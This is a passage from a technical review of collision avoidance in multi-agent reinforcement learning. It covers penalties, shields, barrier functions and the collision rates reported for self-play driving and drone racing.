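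Joint randomisation closes the gap. Before a run, the team draws one complete set of individual policies, either from a common source of random numbers or by having one agent draw and tell the others. Each agent then acts on its own observations. Khan and Subramanian prove that the occupation measures of such joint draws form a convex set, even when the agents have private information. Drawing from deterministic policies is enough, so a fleet could store a few of these and share a random seed. If each agent makes its own draw before the run, the team gains nothing over agents that randomise independently at each step.

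Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, claim a zero gap under a different condition. They consider one shared constraint and assume that every agent can always bring the expected cost strictly below the limit by itself, whatever the others do. A collision constraint often satisfies this assumption, since either robot can wait.

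A small example contradicts the claim for agents that randomise independently. Two robots carry a beam, and each chooses a speed once. The team earns 2 if both move fast, 1 if both move slowly and nothing if their speeds differ. Moving fast together has a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.1. Either robot can reduce the cost to zero by moving slowly. If a shared random draw set both speeds, the robots could move fast together in one run out of ten and earn 1.1 on average, which is also the value that the search over weights finds. Independent robots do best by always moving slowly, which earns 0.1 less, because a robot that occasionally moves fast will usually do so while the other moves slowly. The example also fits the assumptions of the 2023 theorem.

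### When a large penalty still works for a team

A team does not always need a shared coin. Chen and colleagues show that the gap is positive only when independent agents cannot carry out any of the best joint policies under the constraints. At the doorway with a budget of one collision per hundred runs, one robot can always drive on while the other drives on in a tenth of the runs and waits in the rest. Only one robot randomises, so the two achieve the best mixture without a common signal.

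Agents can often obey a strict ban on collisions without randomizing their actions. Suppose they all observe the full state and share one reward, there are finitely many states and actions, and at least one deterministic joint policy never causes a collision. For any fixed penalty, the team then faces an ordinary decision problem over joint actions, which always has a deterministic best policy. Alatur and colleagues point out that a deterministic joint policy can be split into individual policies without loss, because each agent carries out its own part.

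There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a sufficient penalty follows directly. Let $V_{\max}$ be the highest task return of any of them, $V_{\text{safe}}$ the highest return of one that never collides, and $c_{\min}$ the smallest expected discounted number of collisions among those that can collide. Every policy that can collide is worse than the best safe one if

$$r > \frac{V_{\max} - V_{\text{safe}}}{c_{\min}}.$$

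At the doorway, this gives $(5-2)/0.1 = 30$, the threshold found before.

Each assumption matters. The robots at the crossing violate the first, because neither can observe which robot it is. With individual rewards, a robot may gain by deviating from the joint policy that is best for the team. If speeds and distances vary continuously, some policies may have arbitrarily small collision risks, so $c_{\min}$ is zero and no finite penalty is sufficient. Even in a finite problem, $c_{\min}$ can be so small that the required penalty is too large to learn from. Private observations alone do not invalidate the argument in a task of fixed length, but they may leave standing still as the only policy that never causes a collision.

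The agents must also settle on the same optimal policy. At the crossing with labelled robots, the team earns 1.9 whether A or B goes first. If A follows the policy in which A goes first and B follows the policy in which B goes first, they collide, even though each is doing its part of an optimal policy.

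## What the guarantee of a shield depends on

Two robots that follow different plans for the same crossing can collide however large the penalty is. A central shield prevents this by checking their joint action before either one moves. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates shielding as the only surveyed approach whose safety guarantees hold in practice as well as in theory. That rating is fair for two robots with a known model, but the assumptions behind the proofs become much harder to satisfy with more robots or a model that has to be learned.

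### What the proofs assume

A shield's proof covers only the collisions that its model can predict, so it does not cover those caused by errors in a learned model. The shields of Xiao and colleagues prevented all collisions when the dynamics were known, but not when they relied on a neural network that had learned to predict each agent's next position. The safety rate stayed above 90 per cent with four and with eight agents. This rate is apparently the share of steps without a collision, so at 90 per cent, five steps in a 50-step run would include a collision. Xiao and colleagues had also removed the agents' brake action for this test, so some collisions may have happened because no safe action existed, not because the network was wrong.

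The shield also needs up-to-date positions. Suppose two robots approach each other at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Together they need 1 metre to stop. If position readings arrive 0.2 seconds late, the robots are 0.4 metres closer than the reported distance. A shield that waits to brake until the reported distance leaves exactly 1 metre for stopping therefore has only 0.6 metres, and the robots cross the safety distance while still closing at about 1.3 metres per second. A wider margin solves this if the engineer knows the longest possible delay. Garg and colleagues note that many methods ignore communication delays.

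The robots must also start in a state from which they can stay safe. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that prevented every violation in one set of drone simulations, except in runs that began with drones already too close together.

Finally, each robot's filter depends on what the other robots do. In the cooperative version of Choi and colleagues' filter, two robots solve the same optimisation problem and each carries out its own part, which works only if both use the same inputs. In the earlier barrier example, two robots could approach each other at no more than 1 metre per second, and the filter slowed each from 0.75 to 0.5. If robot A's filter wrongly takes B's proposed speed to be 0.25, it leaves A at 0.75. B still slows only to 0.5, so they approach each other at 1.25, above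 the limit. A second version needs no agreement because it assumes the worst about the other robot, but it rules out many more states. In a corridor where robots cannot reverse, for example, it cannot treat any distance as safe, because the other robot might never brake.

### Safe in pairs, unsafe together

Many filters check robots two at a time, which can fail when a third robot is nearby. Suppose three robots are in a corridor too narrow for passing. The middle one stands still, and the other two, each 2.4 metres away from it, drive towards it from opposite sides at 2 metres per second. Each robot can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and their centres must stay at least 0.5 metres apart.

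| Pair | Distance now | Distance needed | How the pair stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 2.4 m | 1.5 m | Left brakes, middle moves right |
| Middle and right | 2.4 m | 1.5 m | Right brakes, middle moves left |
| Left and right | 4.8 m | 4.5 m | Both brake |

Every pair passes the check, yet a violation is certain. The outer robots need 2 metres each to stop, so they end up at most 0.8 metres apart, but the middle robot needs 1 metre between them, 0.5 on each side. It could keep its distance from either neighbour by moving away, but that would bring it closer to the other. If the outer robots had each started 2.5 metres from the middle one, all three would have been safe.

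Choi and colleagues call such a state a "leaky corner", a term from reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can avoid danger. They show the same problem in a simulation of three air taxis, where every pair starts out safe but the taxis still come too close to each other.

A check on all three robots at once would find the problem, but it requires a lot of computation. Choi and colleagues computed the safe set for two air taxis in under an hour on one graphics processor. Five numbers describe the pair: two for relative position, one for relative heading, and the two speeds. Three taxis require nine numbers. On a grid with 50 points per dimension, the four extra dimensions multiply the number of points by 6.25 million, so a computation that took an hour would take about 700 years.

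### Training agents to avoid conflicts

Choi and colleagues therefore train the agents to stay out of situations that their filter cannot handle. For each pair, they compute in advance the greatest separation that the two agents can maintain if they cooperate,

$$V = \max_{a_i,\,a_j}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \text{distance}(t),$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the agents' future actions. The barrier function is $V$ minus the safety distance. At run time, each agent finds the neighbour with the lowest barrier value and filters its action against that neighbour alone. In the corridor, the middle robot's two neighbours tie at $1.4 - 0.5 = 0.9$, and dealing with either one leaves the other.

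The learned policy has to prevent this. Choi and colleagues define a conflict range, beyond which an agent can keep clear of a neighbour whatever the neighbour does. They prove that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if every pair is safe and at most one neighbour is within this range. An agent with two or more neighbours in range incurs a penalty during training. Each approaching neighbour adds

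$$(r_{\text{conflict}} - d)\, d\, v,$$

where $r_{\text{conflict}}$ is the conflict range, $d$ the distance to the neighbour and $v$ the closing speed. For drones with a conflict range of 1 metre, a neighbour 0.6 metres away and closing at 0.5 metres per second adds 0.12. If no other neighbour is in range, the penalty is zero, because the filter can handle a single encounter. The method thus still uses a penalty, but for crowding instead of collisions.

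During the first half of training, the agents have neither the filter nor the penalty. The safety distance then grows from zero to its full value. This schedule lets the agents explore, but the shield's guarantee doesn't hold during training, so the schedule is suitable only for simulation.

In simulation, drones trained in groups of four had no near-collisions when eight of them crossed between two parallel lines. With a simpler, hand-designed barrier function, drones were too close in 8.8 per cent of the recorded data. Choi and colleagues write that only their method "guarantees 100% safety" with more agents, but their evidence is 25 runs without a near-collision, and they later limit the formal guarantee to pairs of agents. The theorem shows that one agent has a safe move available, but it doesn't show that its neighbours' evasive moves are compatible with each other.

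In a hardware test, three small drones had to pass through two shared waypoints and then land. They finished in 12.95 seconds with a policy trained with the filter. With a policy trained without it, they took 25.29 seconds, because the filter, which was still active during the flight, kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, and that drone had to make another approach.

The air-taxi simulations are harder because the aircraft turn slowly and cannot stop. Each row of the table averages 25 runs. A near-collision means that two aircraft are less than 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

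| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Data with near-collisions | Data with several neighbours in conflict range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| 8 aircraft merging | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| 8 aircraft merging | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
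| 16 aircraft crossing | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| 16 aircraft crossing | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was fastest and had the fewest near-collisions in both scenarios. At the crossing, its near-collision rate was almost the same as that of the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, although its trips were a third shorter. Training with the filter alone more than doubled that rate. The crowding penalty therefore mattered for safety, but no version always kept the aircraft apart.

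### More robots and less information

Central shields take so much computation that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could use them with only two agents on their grid maps. The shields of Xiao and colleagues have the same problem when all the agents gather in one place, because the shields then merge into a single central one. The computation is therefore slowest when a collision is most likely, and the agents need the result while they are moving. Larger grid cells reduce the work, but Garg and colleagues point out that they can make agents overly cautious. Smaller cells quickly increase the work, since halving the cell width on a flat map multiplies the number of joint positions of four agents by $4^4 = 256$.

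A decentralised shield instead gives each agent its own list of permitted actions. Because the agents choose separately, every combination of listed actions must be safe. Suppose $n$ robots meet at a crossing that only one may enter. There are $n + 1$ safe joint actions: everyone waits, or exactly one robot goes. Separate lists can permit only two of these, since at most one robot may have "go" on its list. With four robots, the shields rule out three of the five safe joint actions, and all four robots must still agree on which one may go.

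Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that earlier decentralised shields required either communication between nearby agents or a full view of the state by every agent. Without such conditions, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Their own method needs no model, but it keeps the full view. A network gives each action of agent $i$ a safety score $F_i$ between 0 and 1, and the shield permits actions that score above 0.5. During training, the individual scores form a joint score

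$$F(s,a) = \max\Big\{D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\Big\},$$

which should be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. If both robots at a crossing go, $F$ should be near 0, so at least one robot's score for "go" must be low, and its shield blocks that action. The separate network $D$ lets $F$ stay high for safe combinations that the individual shields nevertheless block. Scaling the scores so that each agent's best action always scores 1 ensures that every agent has a permitted action.

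The proof assumes that the network has learned $F$ correctly, which it can do only after seeing some collisions. Melcer and colleagues also assume that every state has a safe joint action, but this can be false when agents have momentum. In tests with two agents, unsafe actions fell to zero on a grid map and in a cooking game. On the grid, agents lost a little reward per step, so at first they learned to collide immediately to end the episode. This is more direct evidence than Hao's robot arm that agents will crash to avoid further losses. The learned shield soon blocked those collisions. In the cooking game, agents with a large collision penalty learned nothing useful, while shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded ones that kept colliding.

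### When no safe action exists

A filter needs some response when its rules conflict. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, let a central filter break its rules at a price. The filter solves

$$\min_{a,\,\varepsilon}\ \lVert a - \pi(x)\rVert^2 + \rho \sum_j \varepsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(x) + g_j(x)^\top a \le C_j + \varepsilon_j,\quad \varepsilon_j \ge 0.$$

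Here $\pi(x)$ is the joint action that the policies propose in state $x$, and $c_j$ is a measure of danger that should stay below $C_j$. A pretrained network supplies $g_j$, the effect of the action on that measure. The slack $\varepsilon_j$ is the amount by which the filter breaks rule $j$, and $\rho$ is the penalty per unit of slack.

If $\rho$ is high enough, the filter breaks no rule that it could have kept. Suppose a policy proposes an acceleration of 3 and the limit is 1. Reducing the acceleration to 1 requires $\rho$ to be at least 4, because the squared distance from the proposal is growing at a rate of 4 at that point. If $\rho$ is 2, the filter reduces the acceleration only to 2, which exceeds the limit by 1. A high enough $\rho$ is a sufficient finite penalty, like those in the case for penalties alone. It is more dependable than a penalty in the reward because the filter solves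 a small problem exactly at every step instead of learning from rare collisions.

When rules conflict, this filter minimises the sum of the violations, not the largest single violation. Suppose a robot between two neighbours must accelerate by at least 0.1 to the right to satisfy one rule and by at least 0.1 to the left to satisfy the other. Any acceleration between these values violates the two rules by a total of 0.2, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes 0.5 to the right, the filter picks 0.1 to the right, which satisfies the first rule and violates the second by the full 0.2.

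Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared this soft filter with a hard one in 8,000-episode training runs with three agents. All the agents, including those without a filter, had a collision penalty in their reward. Under normal conditions, neither filter allowed a collision. The researchers then started some agents in unsafe states or disturbed their movements at random.

| Condition | Episodes in which the hard rules had no solution | Collisions per episode, penalty only | Collisions per episode, hard filter | Collisions per episode, soft filter |
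|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 20.9% | 21.8 | 3.4 | 0.50 |
| Random disturbances | 56.7% | 24.4 | 14.0 | 0.49 |

The soft filter was far safer, but the hard one had a weak fallback, which was to leave the proposed actions uncorrected when it could not satisfy all its rules at once. Braking, as in *MAMPS*, would have been stronger. The soft filter also lowered the reward when agents started in unsafe states, although Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say it did not stop the agents from reaching their targets.

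### Learned barrier functions

Engineers can derive barrier functions by hand for simple robots, but this becomes difficult with many agents or complicated dynamics. Several methods therefore train a neural network $B$ as the barrier function, usually together with the policy. Garg and colleagues describe a training loss with three main parts:

- $[B(x)]_+$ in unsafe states, where $B$ should be negative;
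- $[-B(x)]_+$ in states that the designer takes to be safe, where $B$ should be positive;
- $[-\dot B(x) - \alpha B(x)]_+$ in all sampled states, where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the policy.

As before, $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Without the second part, a network could reduce the loss by classifying almost every state as unsafe. The third part is the continuous-time barrier condition, in which $\alpha$ limits how fast $B$ may fall.

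*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* introduces MACBF, which trains one barrier function and one policy that all agents share, using only what each agent observes nearby. GCBF and its successor GCBF+ use graph neural networks, which can handle a changing number of neighbours. GCBF also gives distant neighbours less weight, so that the barrier value does not jump when one comes into range. Garg and colleagues report that such methods train with a few tens of agents and then run with thousands. They add that the policies are often unsafe unless a run-time correction adjusts any action that fails the barrier condition, and that this correction needs the neighbours' actions as input.

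The proof requires the barrier function's conditions to hold along the whole boundary of the safe set, but a loss of zero shows only that they hold at the sampled states. The robots can leave the set through a single gap. Running with thousands of agents does not prove that the barrier function is valid either. A million samples are equivalent to a grid with about 16 points per dimension for two air taxis and fewer than five for three. Garg and colleagues write that exact checks are generally impractical for networks of more than a few hundred neurons, and that existing tools could not handle graph networks at all.

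Choi and colleagues' comparison shows that such a method can fail in a setting only moderately different from training. DGPPO learns barrier functions and a policy together without a model of the dynamics. With four drones, as in training, it had near-collisions in 0.04 per cent of the data. With eight drones crossing between two lines, the figure was 9.1 per cent, although all of them reached their goals. The test favours Choi and colleagues' own method, which had the exact dynamics, but DGPPO's learned barrier functions still did not keep the drones apart.

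### Deadlock

Even a perfect shield guarantees only that robots will not collide, not that they will reach their goals. Suppose two robots drive straight at each other across an open floor. A barrier function based on distance limits how fast the gap closes, so the smallest correction slows the robots along the line between them and adds no sideways movement. They stop at the safety distance and stay there, although there is room to pass on either side. The drones that deadlocked in Vinod and colleagues' study used a filter of this general kind.

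A priority rule or a slight preference for one side can break the symmetry. Agents can also learn to go round each other if the filter is active in training. In a simulated version of Choi and colleagues' hardware course, drones trained without the filter reached an average of 2.14 of their three waypoints, while drones trained with it reached 2.78. Adding the crowding penalty gave 2.71, so the improvement came from practice with the filter. Such averages do not guarantee that every agent arrives, and Garg and colleagues list guaranteeing both safety and arrival as an open problem.

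### Policies that rely on the shield

A shield can also remove the agents' reason to learn safe behaviour. If it changes "go" to "wait" whenever going is unsafe, proposing either one leads to the same action and reward. The policy may then keep proposing "go", and the robot will crash if someone removes the shield.

One response, used by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, is to store the filtered action that the agent carried out, instead of the one it proposed, and train on that, so the critic learns the value of what happened. But the training data then contains few unsafe actions, so the critic has to extrapolate their values. If driving at 0.5 metres per second earned more than driving at 0.3, the critic may estimate that 0.75 would be better still, even though the filter has never allowed that speed near another robot.

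Another response is to penalise corrections, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do. For a single agent, any positive penalty is enough in principle, because the agent could have proposed the corrected action itself and earned the same reward without the penalty. With several agents, the penalty may have to be larger. Suppose both robots at the earlier crossing propose to go, and the shield picks one at random to wait. The robot that goes earns 1, and the other earns 0.9 minus a correction penalty $c$. Proposing to go therefore earns an average of $0.95 - 0.5c$, while proposing to wait earns 0.9. If $c$ is below 0.1, each robot does better by continuing to propose "go", and without the shield they would collide at every meeting.

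Sheebaelhamd and colleagues suggest that a reward based on corrections might eventually make their central filter unnecessary, but they leave this to future work. The simplest solution is to keep the shield. Penalising corrections is still worthwhile, because the shield relies on sensors and models that sometimes fail. If the shield fails in one meeting out of 10,000 and the policies always propose an unsafe joint action, the robots collide once in 10,000 meetings. If the policies propose one only once in a hundred meetings, and independently of the shield's failures, the rate falls to one in a million. A faulty sensor that feeds both the policies and the shield would break that independence.

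## Collision rates of agents trained with penalties

A shield's proof covers every run its model allows, but for agents trained only with a collision penalty, the evidence of safety is a count of collisions in tests. That count is a more reliable guide to later use when there are more tests and they closely resemble that use.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a policy collides in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that $N$ runs in a row contain no collision is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

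$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the policy's true collision rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 or as low as zero, and the test isn't long enough to distinguish the two with much confidence. The thirty clean runs of Abdalwhab and colleagues' factory robots are consistent with a collision rate as high as 9.5 per cent. Showing that a policy collides in fewer than one run in a million takes about 3 million clean runs.

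A test with a few collisions still gives a useful upper bound on the collision rate. The bound rises from $3/N$ with no collisions in $N$ runs to about $4.7/N$ with one and about $10.5/N$ with five.

The bound assumes independent runs. If 1,000 runs start from just ten arrangements, and the robots always behave the same way from a given arrangement, the test amounts to ten runs and the bound is 26 per cent. Choosing a policy by its test result also weakens the evidence. If a designer tests 20 policies that each collide in 3 of every 1,000 runs on average, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will complete 1,000 runs without a collision. The designer therefore needs fresh runs to test the chosen policy.

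Most importantly, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. Robots with conflicting right-of-way conventions, for example, need to be tested with each other and not only with their training partners. Heavier robots with longer braking distances would also need a new test, as would a more crowded floor. In Xiao and colleagues' navigation tests, increasing the number of penalised agents from 4 to 12 multiplied the number of pairs by 11 but the number of collisions per run by 29.

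In their 2023 survey, Garg and colleagues say that multi-agent reinforcement learning without constraints offers no safety guarantee, either in theory or in practice. Measured collision rates can still be very low.

### Self-play driving

The strongest evidence for penalties comes from simulated traffic. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where up to 150 cars, cyclists and pedestrians share a town and all run the same neural network. They used no recordings of human drivers, no constraint and no shield. An agent that collides at speed $v$, in metres per second, receives

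$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is drawn at random between 0 and 3 for each agent in each episode, and the policy receives it as an input. One network therefore learns both reckless and cautious driving, and the operator can choose between them after training. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching each waypoint or destination. It is penalized by up to 3 for leaving the road and up to 1 for crossing a stop line at a red light, and there are smaller terms for comfort, lane-keeping, reversing and progress. The reward contains no penalty for coming close to another vehicle.

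This penalty is far too small by the test that Knox and colleagues apply to driving rewards. With $\alpha = 3$, a crash at 10 metres per second incurs a penalty of 4. For a trip with a single destination, driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked, even if the car crashes on almost one trip in five. The penalty is also small compared with the loss from delay. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so delaying a reward of 1 by one second reduces its value by about 0.003. Under this reward, saving that second would justify a crash risk of roughly 1 in 1,000.

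The trained cars crashed far less often than either calculation would allow. In the long test, they averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road), equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving at about 20 kilometres per hour. They probably crashed so rarely because careful driving lost them almost no time, so even a modest penalty favoured it.

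#### How the cars learned from rare crashes

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight GPUs. It cost under \$8,000, or less than \$5 per million kilometres. A crash that happens once in a million kilometres would occur about 1,600 times in that run, so the objection that a learner hardly ever experiences rare crashes is much weaker.

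Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also filtered the experience the network learns from. Once the cars drive reasonably well, most steps are uneventful, and the critic predicts their outcome almost perfectly. The algorithm discards every step whose advantage, the difference between the estimated outcome and the critic's prediction, is below 1 per cent of a running maximum. This removes about 80 per cent of the data and keeps the steps the critic predicted less well, including crashes and narrow escapes. In shorter training runs without this filter, the policy scored substantially lower on one driving benchmark and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time.

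The training traffic was also unpredictable. No agent could observe another's destination or reward weights. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. The network did not learn from these impaired agents' experience, but the other agents had to learn to avoid them.

#### What the incident rate measures

The test conditions were easier than those in training. Fifty cars drove in each simulation, all with the most cautious collision setting. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, restored normal traffic lights and let the policy choose actions 15 times a second instead of about three. They also increased the vehicle size in the policy's observations by 10 centimetres on each side to add a safety margin. Under these conditions, roughly one in 18,000 ten-minute simulations would contain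 an incident.

For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The comparison is loose, partly because police reports omit many minor scrapes that the simulator would count. On the other hand, human drivers face strangers, bad weather and mechanical faults, while each simulated car met only copies of itself. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), published the same month, still described driving agents trained by reinforcement learning as performing far below the human standard.

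When incidents are this rare, simulator errors account for a large share of them. Most of the remaining departures from the road involved gaps in the map between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the crashes, and fixed the bugs they found. They do not break down the incidents that remained in the final self-play test.

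Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do break down the causes of collisions in tests in other simulators, where other software controlled the traffic. Waymax replays scenes recorded on real streets, with cars that follow the recorded drivers' paths and adjust their speed by a fixed rule. The trained policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers attribute 55.6 per cent of these to unavoidable manoeuvres by the rule-based cars, such as swerving into the trained car, and 41.7 per cent to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They judged the other five avoidable and the trained car's fault. In nuPlan, another simulator based on recorded traffic, they blamed none of the 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two from other vehicles that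 ran red lights.

Even if we accept these judgements, the change of partners made a large difference. The Waymax scenes last eight seconds each and 98 hours in total, so five avoidable collisions amount to one in about 20 hours of driving, compared with one incident of any kind in 17.5 years of driving in self-play. Harder conditions explain part of the gap, since the recorded scenes include merges and unprotected turns, and perception errors or aggressive rule-based drivers contributed to the avoidable collisions. But the self-play figure clearly cannot be used to estimate the collision rate in mixed traffic.

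#### Later work on self-play driving

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the GIGAFLOW results with another fast simulator, PufferDrive. Its models did not perform as well. The project made major changes to the training process and aimed at eventual deployment in Tartu, Estonia, rather than at matching the original scores, so it was not a strict replication. Still, the result suggests that GIGAFLOW's low incident rate depends on details of training and not on the penalty alone.

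GIGAFLOW gives each car a list of its neighbours' positions, sizes and velocities. *Pictura* (2026) points out that very few on-board sensors, if any, can supply such a list, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play results in driving all relied on such inputs. Both propose ways to train agents on images instead.

*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. It adds a reward for driving as a model of human behaviour would. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy's driving was already fairly human-like, but they tested it only in simulation and make no claim about real roads.

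### Drone racing

Racing is a harder test because slowing down to avoid a collision can lose the race. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to fly three laps of a 75-metre course at up to 22 metres per second. All the drones start at the same distance from the first gate, which is 1.5 metres wide.

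Each drone earns reward for every metre of progress, plus a little for its position in the race. When the distance $d$ to the nearest opponent falls below 0.2 metres, the drone loses

$$(0.01\,v + 1)\,e^{-7(d-0.1)/0.1}$$

per step, where $v$ is its speed. A collision occurs at 0.1 metres. It costs another $1 + 0.01v$ and, nine times out of ten, ends the run. In the remaining cases the drones fly on, because some real contacts are harmless.

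The future reward a drone loses when a crash ends the run probably deters collisions more than either penalty does. At a typical 15 metres per second and 50 decisions a second, a drone receives a reward of 0.3 per step for progress. With a discount factor of 0.985, the progress reward it would lose after a crash is worth about $0.3/0.015 = 20$, while the collision penalty is 1.15. The proximity penalty exceeds the reward for progress only in the last 2 centimetres before contact. Two drones approaching each other at 5 metres per second cross the penalised zone in a single step, so they get little warning from this penalty.

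Training takes 200 million steps, or about 46 days of flight, which a single graphics processor simulates in 27 hours. The drones first learn to fly as if alone, with opponents that they can neither see nor hit, and then learn to race. Three quarters of the time, a learning drone races against earlier versions of itself. Otherwise its opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, some trained alone and others trained in a group of four. Geles and colleagues call this league play.

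#### Collision rates in simulation

Geles and colleagues first raced each policy against copies of itself, with one to eight drones on the course. The average crash rate was 23.30 per cent with league play and 77.99 per cent for drones trained alone, a reduction of 70 per cent. These rates include collisions with gates and walls, but most crashes involved another drone. The drones trained alone never observed their opponents, and in a four-drone race they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the collision penalty from the effects of seeing opponents and racing against them in training.

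An experiment with four drones is a better test of what the penalty does not determine. The drones learned together, each with its own policy. They settled on complementary racing lines and almost never collided with one another. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average. The experiment produced the same kind of failure as the earlier constructed example of robots with opposite right-of-way conventions.

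Drones trained with league play did better, completing about 90 per cent of the course in groups of four, the number used in training, and 56 per cent in groups of eight. These figures make the results look better than crash rates would, because a drone that crashes halfway still counts as 50 per cent. If every crash happened at the halfway point, 90 per cent completion would mean that one drone in five crashed.

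Geles and colleagues also ran 64,000 four-drone races between policies from different training methods. Drones trained by league play had the highest completion rate, and their average lap of 4.96 seconds was only 0.03 seconds slower than that of drones trained alone. Drones trained only against earlier versions of themselves completed about 80 per cent of their races. The league-play drones had already trained against two of the types they faced, drones trained alone and drones trained in a group. The results are therefore good evidence for training against varied opponents, but weaker evidence of how league-play drones would perform against unfamiliar types.

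#### Collision rates in flight

The policies then flew real drones without further training. Every drone finished in all three races with two drones and all three races with three drones. The approximation $3/N$ doesn't work for so few races, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the collision rate after three clean races. These flights show that the policies can work outside simulation, but they leave the collision rate almost unknown.

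With four drones, the average completion was 90.87 per cent over three races. Each drone had 21 gates to pass per race, so the drones missed 23 of 252 gates in total. A drone can miss at most 21 gates in one race, so at least two of the twelve runs were unfinished.

Geles and colleagues also raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five races with one autonomous drone, the drone finished every time but touched Schaepper's drone once, so a perfect completion rate does not rule out collisions. In four races with three autonomous drones, none hit Schaepper's drone, but two collided with each other in one race. Schaepper had finished all ten of his solo trials, but he completed 53 per cent of the course in the first set of races and 58 per cent in the second.

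Geles and colleagues attribute Schaepper's crashes to competitive pressure, and he reported that falling behind forces a pilot to take more risks. But he also had less information than the autonomous drones, because he saw the course through his drone's forward camera while a system of 42 cameras gave them the position and velocity of every competitor. Nine races with a single pilot are not enough to separate the effects of pressure and limited information.

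Another experiment tested the effect of downwash, the air a drone pushes down as it flies. Two drones flew in circles, with one flying half a metre above the other so that its downwash could disturb the lower one. Drones trained without simulated downwash held their altitude when flying alone but lost it when following another drone. Those trained with it kept a steady altitude and sped up to get ahead of the turbulent air. A collision test in a simulator that omits downwash would miss this disturbance, which occurs whenever real drones fly close together.

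Geles and colleagues conclude that safe coexistence depends on training with other agents and not on separate safety constraints. Their results support the importance of training with other agents but do not establish that constraints are unnecessary, because none of the five training methods they compared used a constraint or a shield.

### Conditions that accompany low collision rates

The table brings together the rates from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues for driving and from Geles and colleagues for racing.

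| Task | Agents | Collision terms | Training | Measured rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving | 50 cars | Sparse, larger at higher speed | 1.6 billion km | 1 collision or road departure per 3 million km | Simulation, copies of one cautious policy |
| Waymax street scenes | 1 trained car in other traffic | As above | As above | Collisions in 0.42% of scenes, 5 of 187 judged avoidable | Simulation, rule-based cars, 8 seconds per scene |
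| nuPlan street scenes | 1 trained car in other traffic | As above | As above | Collisions in 1.3% of scenes, none blamed on the trained car | Simulation, rule-based cars |
| Drone racing | 1 to 8 drones | Proximity term and sparse penalty, most collisions end the run | 200 million steps | 23.3% crash rate, including gates and walls | Simulation, copies of one policy |
| Drone racing | 4 drones | As above | As above | At least 2 of 12 drones did not finish | Real flight, 3 races |
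| Drone racing | 3 drones and a human pilot | As above | As above | Autonomous drones collided in 1 of 4 races | Real flight |

Experiments support some of the conditions behind the lower rates. In the drone races, the same policies almost never collided with the partners they had trained with, but often crashed with copies of themselves. Density was also tested, by adding drones without retraining the policy. In both tests, a low collision rate depended on conditions close to those of training.

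In one experiment, more training improved both safety and progress with the same reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saved versions of their policy during training and tested each one on a road where an accident blocked all lanes but one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but often failed to merge. After 100 billion, every car got through without an incident in 100 runs, though that is too few runs to rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent.

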